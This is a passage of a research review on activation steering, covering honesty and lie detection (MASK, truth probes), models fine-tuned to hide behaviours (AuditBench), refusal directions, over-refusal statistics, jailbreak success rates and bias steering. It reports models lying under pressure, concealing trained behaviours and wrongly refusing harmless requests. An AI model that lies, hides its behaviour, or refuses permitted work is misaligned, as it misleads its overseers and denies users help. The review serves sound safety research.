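A model that repeats a misconception it has learned is incorrect but honest. It is dishonest if it answers a neutral question correctly and then gives a false answer because its instructions tell it to protect a company.

Li and colleagues changed how often a model answers correctly, which is what TruthfulQA measures, and von Rütte and colleagues did the same in the six-concept study. Neither group checked what the model would have answered under neutral conditions, so we can't tell from their results whether honesty also changed.

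*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty alone. Each of its 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, a prompt that pressures the model to say something false about it, and neutral questions about the same proposition. The researchers ask the model the neutral question three times, add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts this belief, whether or not the belief is true. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers where the model has no consistent belief. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4%.

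Larger models are more accurate on this test but, if anything, lie more under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Ren and colleagues note that among newer models, larger ones also do better on TruthfulQA, so a high score there is weak evidence of honesty.

Ren and colleagues also tested a method closely related to steering. They trained small add-on weights until the model's activations matched activations shifted toward honesty. This raised the honesty score by 6.6 points in Llama-2-7B and 13.1 points in Llama-2-13B, while adding an instruction to be honest raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. As of early 2025, changing activations had no clear advantage over instructing the model to be honest.

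### Is there a general truth direction?

If models represented truth along a single direction, the same vector would work for history questions, arithmetic and lies. Researchers have mainly tested this by training a probe on one kind of truth and applying it to another. They usually score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false example above every true one scores 0.

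In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) concluded that no single direction tracks the correctness of a model's answers across tasks. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The probes transferred between similar general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Natural Questions and TriviaQA were the exception, at more than 0.7. A probe trained on six datasets did considerably worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, as did the best weighted sum of the other six directions.

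"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these numbers. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Some of the probe directions may therefore overlap considerably. The failure to predict the seventh dataset is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how one measures angles.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. Working mainly with Llama-3.3-70B, they collected true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also included sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In a further set, expectation-inverted lies, the prompt tells the model to pretend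 to be dishonest, so that a true statement violates expectations.

Probes trained on any of the five types worked on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A single probe trained on the five types and both kinds of lie did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails to transfer, a general direction may still exist that training on one domain didn't find.

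They also question cosine similarity as a measure. Activations vary a lot along fewer than 100 directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and a probe's weights on the latter make no practical difference. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison of two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

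Two probes with weights $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they seem to be near-opposites. But if the first entry has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.001, and the two are uncorrelated, the cosine weighted by variance is 0.95, and in practice the probes classify inputs in nearly the same way. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

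To separate the directions, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on the result, and repeated this several times. The first of these general directions was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing all the directions that several domains shared, they trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate in their own domains but close to chance in the others.

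Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B with both the domain-specific directions and the general one. For 1,024 factual questions, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which worsens the odds by about 7%. Where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, steering changed almost nothing. These effects on correctness are very small, but they come from one layer and one steering strength, and the 2024 comparison found that both can change the result a great deal.

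*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) also focuses on the choice of layer. The study trained probes at every layer of four models, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, to detect whether a statement in the input is true. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A probe that checks whether the city and country belong together, and ignores the word "not", would produce this result. The problem had disappeared by the middle layers.

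Other failures persisted in later layers. A probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") scored 0.57 on statements about five, although a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic did much worse on two or three steps. The prompt's wording also affected the probe directions for simple facts, which were almost at right angles to the earlier ones when Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of only presenting it.

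Poulis and colleagues did no steering, but their results give a reason not to choose layers by probe accuracy. A vector from layer 7 would partly track something other than truth, even though probe accuracy on simple affirmative statements would make that layer look like an excellent choice.

Most of these results conflict less than the titles suggest, because a "general" truth direction may be a sum of specific ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, several unrelated directions can add up to one that works for all of them. Azizian and colleagues also trained a probe on all seven datasets at once, and it did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. Adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well. Ying and colleagues consider the possibility that their general direction is such a sum, which would explain why it detects truth well but steers badly. It would also explain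 why detectors have trouble with kinds of lie that weren't included in the sum. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompted models on unfamiliar cases.

For steering, the practical advice would be to build the vector from examples that resemble the intended use.

### Steering for honesty in 2026

Herbster and colleagues followed this advice in part and got much broader transfer than the probing studies would suggest. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a system prompt tells the model that it made a mistake earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two versions of this prompt, which differ only in whether the closing instruction is to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers let the model answer under both, averaged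 the activations over each answer, and trained a logistic regression probe to separate honest from dishonest answers. They mainly used Llama-3.3-70B, which they steered at layer 26 of 80.

The probe supplies a direction and also a threshold, which makes it possible to steer only the tokens that seem dishonest. Let $\hat v$ be the direction scaled to length 1, $\rho = h \cdot \hat v$ a token's position along it, and $m$ the position at which the probe is undecided. Tokens with $\rho \ge m$ stay as they are. For the rest, Herbster and colleagues propose two rules:

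$$\text{target:}\quad h \leftarrow h + (s - \rho)\,\hat v \qquad\qquad \text{mirror:}\quad h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat v$$

The target rule moves every token below the threshold $m$ to the same position $s$. The mirror rule with $\alpha = 1$ reflects each of these tokens across the threshold. Suppose $m = 2$ and $s = 6$. A token at −3 moves to about the same position under both rules, 6 under the target rule and 7 under the mirror rule. A token at 1.5, just below the threshold, moves to 6 under the target rule but only to 2.5 under the mirror rule.

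They used much stronger settings than those in this example. The target was 36 standard deviations above the average honest answer, although averages over whole answers vary less than single tokens do. The mirror strength was 4, which moves a token from below the threshold to seven times as far above it. The resulting figures for Llama-3.3-70B follow, with a dash where they report none.

| Measure | No steering | Constant vector | Target rule | Mirror rule |
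|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty when told to deflect (0–100) | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| MMLU accuracy | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| *Among Us*: win rate of the honest side | 49% | – | 95% | 80% |
| MASK honesty score after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | – | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The target rule produced the best-known result, raising MASK honesty from 53.6% to 81.2%, but it also lowered MMLU by 16 points, more than the constant vector did. Herbster and colleagues attribute the drop to the threshold $m$. In this model, ordinary text that isn't dishonest often falls near or below $m$, and the target rule pushes every such token strongly. The mirror rule barely moves tokens near the threshold, so it loses only about 3 points on MMLU. Its rise in honesty, from 53.6% to 75.5%, is the fairer summary for a model that also has to do other work.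 The drop in general ability depends on the model. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target rule preserved general ability, but a constant vector raised honesty in the deflection scenarios further, to 80, compared with 66 for the target rule and 54 for the mirror rule.

Some of the gain on MASK could also come from evasion. Herbster and colleagues describe their score as the fraction of honest answers, but their unsteered model scores 53.6%, and no model that Ren and colleagues show gives explicitly honest answers more than 46% of the time. Herbster and colleagues probably used Ren and colleagues' standard score, in which an evasive answer counts in the model's favour. If so, steering could raise the score by making the model more evasive, much as answering "I have no comment" raises the truth score on TruthfulQA.

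Herbster and colleagues derived the vector from the deflection scenarios alone and applied it unchanged in three settings besides MASK. In *Among Us*, a game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players to win, they steered only the impostors. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target rule and to 80% with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty on the grounds that these rules cause no measurable loss of capability. But the target rule lowered MMLU by 16 points, so worse play may have contributed to the 95%, and the mirror rule's 80% is safer evidence of honesty.

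The new vector was also tested on *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. An automated investigator tries to uncover the behaviour. It succeeded in 42–44% of cases without steering, 83–91% with the new vector, and only 35–39% with the benchmark's original honesty vector. The new vector clearly helped the investigator, but it is less certain that it made the models honest in Ren and colleagues' sense. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say something false is lying only if it still believes otherwise, and they found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of the seven families of trained models they surveyed.

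Herbster and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which makes a model misbehave on many unrelated topics. Its MASK score fell to 46.2%, and steering with the original model's vector raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the rule, so the direction still worked after fine-tuning. Steering only partly reversed the other misbehaviour. The rate of misaligned answers had risen from 0 to 40.7%, and it fell to 24.2% with the target rule and 20.8% with the mirror rule.

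All four settings concern honesty, and in each the model has an instruction, an incentive or a trained habit that works against disclosure. This could be why one vector transfers so well when truth probes don't. The vector only has to counteract a tendency to conceal, which may look similar in the activations whatever the topic, rather than separate true from false in both geography and arithmetic. A result from Herbster and colleagues supports this explanation. Honesty in the deflection scenarios reached only 38–42 when they steered just the answer tokens, compared with 62–77 when they steered the prompt as well. Much of the effect seems to come from weakening the instruction to deceive as the model reads it.

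Earlier studies had found that steering worked less well than simpler methods. Prompting did better on the AxBench benchmark. In a 2025 Anthropic study, summarized in *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, generic fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Herbster and colleagues say steering had only weak effects in that study, mostly because of poor example data and the wrong choice of layer. They report that their steering cut dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% in the Anthropic study.

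Their results partly support this explanation. The original *AuditBench* vector came from a single contrasting pair of answers and was applied at layer 40, so both the data and the layer were different. The threshold probably doesn't explain the higher honesty, because the constant vector did nearly as well on MASK as the target rule. The probe probably doesn't explain it either, because its direction was almost the same as the difference-in-means direction (average cosine of 0.94). The remaining candidates are the data and the layer, but nobody has varied them one at a time.

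These results don't show that steering works better than the alternatives. The only prompting result in the deflection scenarios comes from replacing the deceptive instruction with the honest one, and that model scored 93, well above any steered model. Prompting is therefore the better choice for someone who controls the system prompt. The case for steering is stronger when someone else wrote the prompt, or when training has made the model hide something.

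### How much is due to the benchmark

TruthfulQA has faults that affect the vectors as well as the scores. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the steering researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a simple set of rules could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom created the benchmark, explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that many reference answers are paraphrases of one another because they were originally meant to help grade written answers. If the model sees all the options together, the odd one out is often correct. Evans, Chua and Lin have released a version that fixes this. The problem doesn't affect Li and colleagues' results, because they scored each answer separately.

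The wording of the answers is a more serious concern for steering. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA, reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, versus 6% of false ones, and that true answers are slightly longer and more hedged. A difference-in-means vector keeps every systematic difference between its two groups, so a vector from TruthfulQA probably includes some tendency to say "no" and to hedge. On questions that invite a misconception, that tendency raises the score even if the model is no better at telling true from false.

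Style can't be the whole explanation. Labeling an answer true only when it opens with a negation would be right about 60% of the time on a balanced set, while a probe on the best attention head in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3%. The transfer gains on other datasets also suggest an effect beyond style. They range from 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points, and the multiple-choice gain on TruthfulQA itself was about 3. TruthfulQA's much larger gain, about 12 points on the combined score, was in written answers, where a tendency to say "no" can help. Li and colleagues didn't test written answers on the other datasets. Steering therefore probably has a small general effect on how often answers are correct, but it is unclear how much of the larger gain would appear on a different benchmark. Whichever vector is used, steering also can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

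Evidence that honesty can be steered does not depend on TruthfulQA. Herbster and colleagues built their vector from their own prompts, which differ only in the closing instruction, and got large gains on two model families and in settings unlike those used to build it. The evidence comes mainly from one group, and the strongest figures come from the steering rule that did the most damage. Still, honesty should be easy to steer, because a model that can answer a neutral question correctly already has the honest answer available, and the vector only has to make the model give it rather than withhold it. Compliance, which scored highest in the 2024 comparison, is also a choice between two responses that the model can already produce.

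## Appropriateness, and how it turned into compliance

The vectors that changed compliance so effectively in the 2024 comparison were meant to elicit appropriateness. Von Rütte and colleagues call an answer appropriate if it helps with a harmless request or declines a harmful one:

| | The model helps | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
| Harmful request | Inappropriate | Appropriate |

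Anyone can tell whether a reply complies from the reply alone, often from its first few words. Judging whether it is appropriate requires reading the request too, because helping is right in one row of the table and wrong in the other.

The requests came from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts with toxicity labels. Some of the resulting appropriateness labels are debatable. For example, refusing to write communist propaganda counts as appropriate, and writing a novelist's story about a perfect murder counts as inappropriate. Even a vector that matched these labels perfectly would have elicited only one view of what is appropriate.

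### How the vector came to represent compliance

The probes' accuracy of 85% to 90% on appropriateness suggests that the models represent whether the reply fits the request, as well as whether the request is harmful and whether the reply complies. If the activations contained only one direction for harmfulness and another for compliance, with no other useful information, a linear probe could only take a weighted sum of the two. No such sum classifies all four cells of the table correctly. The probe would get at most three right, for an accuracy of 75% if the cells are equally common.

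A simple model of the activations shows how a vector for this third quantity can end up controlling compliance. Let $r$ be 1 for a harmless request and −1 for a harmful one, and let $a$ be 1 for a reply that helps and −1 for one that declines. A reply is appropriate when $ra = 1$. Ignoring noise, write

$$h = \mu + r\,u + a\,c + ra\,w$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $u$ is the direction for harmlessness, $c$ the one for compliance and $w$ the one for appropriateness. If a share $q$ of the requests is harmless and every request comes with both replies, the difference-in-means is

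$$v = 2w + 2(2q - 1)\,c$$

The compliance component $c$ cancels out of $v$ when there are equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, but with 70% harmless requests, $v = 2w + 0.8c$. Replies that help begin very differently from replies that decline, so $c$ is probably much longer than the appropriateness component $w$, which would make $v$ mostly a compliance vector.

Von Rütte and colleagues describe their requests as balanced, but the results for the Mistral base model fit a test set with roughly 70% harmless requests. The results for Mistral-instruct, which reached 100% compliance and 66% appropriate answers, fit the same split. If the training examples were similarly uneven, that would explain much of the confusion. A probe that uses only the two separate cues could then reach at most 85% accuracy, rather than 75%, so only the 90% in Llama-2-chat would clearly point to a representation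 of appropriateness itself.

Better balance would not have rescued principal component analysis, because the direction of greatest variation is probably $c$ in any mixture.

### What a constant vector can change

Even a pure $w$ might not have been enough. Let a request's margin be the model's net tendency to help with it, so the model helps if the margin is positive and declines if it is negative. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, adding the same vector to every input shifts every margin by about the same amount. The margins below are invented.

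| Request | No steering | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| A request for help with a crime | −4 | −2 | 1 |

The shift of 2 corrects a mistaken refusal, because "kill" here means stopping a program. The shift of 5 makes the model help with everything. A constant shift can't raise the margin for harmless requests while lowering it for harmful ones. It moves the threshold at which the model declines, but doesn't make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The later layers aren't exactly linear, so the same vector can affect two requests differently, but nothing ensures that the difference favors the harmless one.

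Steering could therefore improve appropriateness in a model that separates harmful from harmless requests well but is too cautious. Llama-2-chat seems to have been such a model. Without steering, it complied with 48.4% of the test prompts, so if about 70% were harmless, at most about 78% of its answers can have been appropriate. At its best steering setting, 94% were appropriate, well above what a model could get by always helping or always declining. Calling appropriateness "impossible to elicit" is therefore too strong for Llama-2-chat, although the vector probably corrected excess caution rather than poor judgement. Mistral-instruct already complied with most prompts, and even its best setting did not raise appropriateness above 66%.

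### Harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts

In 2025, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes a few formatting tokens after the request. They then looked at cases where harmfulness and refusal don't match, namely harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

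At the end of the request, the accepted harmful requests lay closer to other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they lay closer to other accepted requests. Refused harmless requests likewise lay closer to other harmless requests at the first position and to other refused requests at the second. In Llama 2, the difference-in-means directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' presentation slides.

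Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

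The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. The model switched to "Certainly", whereas a vector that only promoted refusal would have favoured "No". The refusal result doesn't prove that the model's assessment of the request stayed the same, because "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and the kind of word that a refusal vector makes more likely.

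The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. A researcher who contrasts harmful with harmless prompts may therefore get a vector for harmfulness, for refusal or for both, depending on the token and the layer.

Refusal seems to use only part of what a model represents about right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tracked moral and refusal directions through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish intermediate versions. The directions that separate moral from neutral text had nearly reached their final form by the end of pretraining, but the refusal direction was largely new in the assistant version, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its closest counterpart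 in the base model.

Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping the harm direction alone changed refusal about as much as swapping a broader set of moral directions, but the model's moral judgements kept changing more as the set grew. This causal test covers only one OLMo model, and in a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B, refusal did change with broader moral content. If the OLMo result is typical, it helps explain how a probe could detect appropriateness in Mistral-instruct while the model still complied with almost everything.

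### How many directions refusal has

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals by models told to decline everything, even a question about nuclear fission and fusion. It defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably produce and suppress a behaviour while keeping the text coherent, where adding more directions helps little.

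One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, but even five were not enough for refusal in general. Vectors from harmful-request refusals also had little effect on general refusal, even though the replies look much the same.

Part of this gap may come from how Wang and colleagues built the vectors. They contrasted two sets of prompts for harmful requests, but two replies to the same harmless query for general refusal. They used the last token of each reply, which comes many tokens after the decision to refuse. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap is due to the concept itself.

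Mistaken refusals are more varied than correct ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as rating the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Correct refusals shared one direction across tasks, while the direction for mistaken refusals changed with the task, and its average cosine similarity with the shared direction was at most 0.41.

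This limits how far a constant vector can correct excess caution. In the invented example above, the mistaken refusal happened to be the one closest to the threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, weakening refusal along the shared direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones, which made the model less appropriate overall. Using a separate correction for each task removed the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the correct ones.

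### Reading the request before steering

If a constant vector can't distinguish between requests, something else has to. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a second vector that only detects what the request is about. Their method, CAST, adds the refusal vector $v$ only if the activation passes a test against this condition vector $c$:

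$$h \leftarrow h + f(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad f(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|h \cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The fraction is the size of the cosine between $h$ and $c$, slightly simplified from the version Lee and colleagues use. A search over the training data picks the threshold $\theta$, the layer for the test, and whether values above or below the threshold trigger steering. In Hermes 2 Pro, the test runs at layer 7, and a value below 0.048 counts as harmful. Once the condition is met, the refusal vector stays on for the rest of the answer.

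To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and contrasted them with ordinary instructions. They then tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of responses that would be appropriate if half of the requests were harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Appropriate responses |
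|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% | 73% → 94% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% | 74% → 90% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% | 59% → 90% |

A model that refused everything would score 50% in the last column, and adding the refusal vector unconditionally raised refusals of all kinds of prompts. CAST therefore elicits appropriateness by the 2024 definition. It uses two vectors for simpler concepts and a human-written rule that connects them, so its success is not evidence that a single vector for appropriateness exists.

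CAST also depends on how well it classifies requests, and these prompts were easy to tell apart. The harmless ones were simple requests, such as naming two countries that use the euro. When Lee and colleagues restricted models to a single topic, the restriction worked better for hate speech, which differs clearly from other topics, than for legal opinions.

Chua and colleagues tested CAST on harder cases. They disguised harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also measured mistaken refusals on the XSTest and CoCoNot benchmarks. XSTest contains safe questions that sound dangerous.

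| Model and method | Successful jailbreaks | Mistaken refusals, XSTest | Mistaken refusals, CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| with CAST | 35.5% | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| with HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, unchanged | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| with CAST | 58.9% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
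| with HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

On Llama, CAST stopped few of the jailbreaks and more than doubled the mistaken refusals. Its condition vector probably reacts more to alarming words and topics than to harmful intent. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found may be a better basis for the test. When they used it to classify requests on Qwen2, it detected 75% of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained for this purpose, detected 17.8%.

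### Training the two concepts together

HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues propose, changes the model instead of steering it. The name stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. Training minimises

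$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

so both cosines have to reach a margin $m$. For harmless prompts, a similar term penalises any positive cosine. Chua and colleagues apply the same terms to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because they found that models often register harm while writing it even if they missed it in the prompt. Further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original.

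HARC gave the best combination of results in the table. It produced far fewer mistaken refusals than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling, because the ordinary version also lacked the term that preserves harmless answers. That term alone probably doesn't explain why HARC produced fewer mistaken refusals on XSTest than the unchanged model.

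The method can only strengthen the model's existing recognition of harm. Jailbreaks that hide a request in computer code produce little activation along either direction, and they still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen.

The wording of refusals in the training data also affects when models refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* splits these refusals into a stock phrase and the reason that follows. Training on the reasons alone reduced mistaken refusals at a similar level of safety, whereas training on the stock phrases led models to rely on superficial cues. This fits the view that models learn the wording of refusals more readily than they learn to judge when to refuse.

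### Bias, fairness and politeness

Fairness is like appropriateness in that the right answer depends on the input. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, describes two people from different groups and asks a question about them, such as which of them is bad at maths. Half of the descriptions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct reply is "can't tell", while the other half contain the answer. A vector that made the model always reply "can't tell" would look perfectly unbiased on the questions without enough information but get all the others wrong, for an accuracy of 50%.

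Steering has nevertheless worked better for bias than this comparison suggests. In *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), vectors for racial, gender, socioeconomic and age bias reduced bias on the BBQ test more than prompting or the correction method Self-Debias. The vectors also transferred to other bias tests and had little effect on general performance.

One explanation is that bias has the same ideal value for every input, namely zero, while the ideal level of compliance is high for some requests and low for others. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) makes use of this. Subtracting a constant vector corrects some inputs too much and others too little, so the method scales the vector by how far each input already lies along the bias direction. For a vector $v$ of length 1,

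$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,(h \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose three inputs lie at 3, 0.5 and −2 along the bias direction, where negative values favour the opposite group. Subtracting a constant 1.5 moves them to 1.5, −1 and −3.5, which makes the bias worse for two of the three. Setting $\lambda = -1$ instead subtracts each input's own position, so all three end up at 0 and no separate condition vector is necessary.

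Zero is the right target only if the direction contains only bias. A direction for gender bias may also carry information about gender that is needed to answer some questions, such as a medical question about pregnancy. Removing the direction would then reduce accuracy as well as bias.

Politeness could mean using polite wording, such as thanks and apologies, or matching the tone to the person and the occasion. Polite wording can be identified from the reply alone, so a constant vector should elicit it about as easily as compliance. Matching the tone, like appropriateness, depends on how the reply relates to the input, so eliciting it would probably require some way of reading the input first.

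Even steering for polite wording could cause concept confusion, in which steering toward one concept changes another correlated with it. Von Rütte and colleagues point to an earlier case in which Zou and colleagues steered for happiness and changed compliance. Polite replies in ordinary conversations are also mostly helpful, so a vector computed from such examples would probably include some compliance. With difference-in-means, a possible remedy is to use equal numbers of polite helpful replies, polite refusals, rude helpful replies and rude refusals, so that compliance cancels out.

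## Humour and creativity

Humour, like politeness, has a tone that readers can recognise from the reply alone, but whether a reply is funny also depends on the prompt. Steering produces a joking tone fairly well, but almost no studies have tested whether it makes answers funnier. Steering has less effect on creativity, and creativity vectors have worked mainly on the same kind of task as the examples used to build them.

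### A joking tone in the 2024 comparison

With the best setting von Rütte and colleagues found for Llama-2-chat, 26% of answers were humorous when they steered the model away from humour and 84% when they steered it towards humour. The ranges were 21% to 83% for Mistral-instruct, 28% to 75% for the Mistral base model and 36% to 71% for the Llama 2 base model. The gain over an unsteered model is smaller than these ranges because the low figures come from models steered away from humour.

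The sample answers suggest that steering mostly changed the tone. Asked "How are you doing?", the steered Llama-2-chat wrote that it was just another day in the life of a chatbot and added two winks and a giggle, spelled out between asterisks. When asked about the speed of an unladen swallow, it added winks, a chuckle, a grin and a comparison with a speeding bullet, but didn't give a speed. The question is a joke by the comedy group Monty Python. The unsteered model explained the reference, while the steered one called it a classic question and did nothing more with the joke.

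The paper shows the openings of eight answers steered toward humour, and none of them has a set-up followed by a punchline. The closest thing to wordplay is "Miss Havish-bloomin'", in a summary of *Great Expectations* requested in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Exclamation marks are much more common. The answer to a request for Java code was just code.

Some answers also became less accurate. To draw a line with the programming library RhinoCommon, the unsteered answer used the library's `Line` class. The steered answer, framed as good news and bad news, was that RhinoCommon has no built-in feature for lines. Another steered answer named the inventor of the first heat engine as Cyrus Jones, born in Ohio in 1815, which is more than a century after the first steam engines. These are only a few examples. Most of the unsteered answers also contain a stray German word, "Unterscheidung", in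 the middle of English text, so something was probably wrong with the way the researchers generated them.

The judge's instructions gave it no reason to mark such answers down. They define a humorous answer as "funny, amusing, or comical" and the opposite as "sincere, factual, boring, or unfunny", so a change of tone can be enough to change the verdict. One example of a humorous reply shown to the judge is a job interviewer saying that the paperwork is a bit messy.

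By its own standard, the judge was fairly accurate. It agreed with the human labels on 92.4% of the test replies, although these were the 512 OpenAssistant replies with the most extreme humour ratings, and steered answers are probably harder to classify. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, a true share $t$ of humorous answers appears as

$$p = 0.924\,t + 0.076\,(1 - t)$$

Solving for $t$ changes the range from 26%–84% to about 22%–90%, so misclassification can't explain the effect. It is still unclear whether the judge requires text to be funny to count it as humorous.

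### Persona vectors for humour

Newer work on humour mostly uses persona vectors, a method Chen and colleagues published in 2025. Researchers write five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair asking for a trait and the other for its opposite, and combine them with the same 20 questions. They average the activations over each reply, then take the difference between the two groups' means. Because both groups answer the same questions, the vector should reflect the topic less than the 2024 humour vector, which came from replies to different prompts.

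The instructions used to build humour vectors still describe humour by its outward signs, which a model can produce without being funny. For example, *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of how steering affects short answers and their scoring, builds its humour vector with the instruction "Use jokes, puns, and playful language to make your answers entertaining."

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that steering a smaller part of a model produced much more humour. They computed a humour vector for each attention head's output and measured how much each head contributed to the vector for the whole attention layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, three heads in layer 20 contributed most. The researchers then compared adding the vector at these heads with adding it elsewhere, while a system prompt instructed the model to stay neutral. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0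 to 100 for humour and for coherence.

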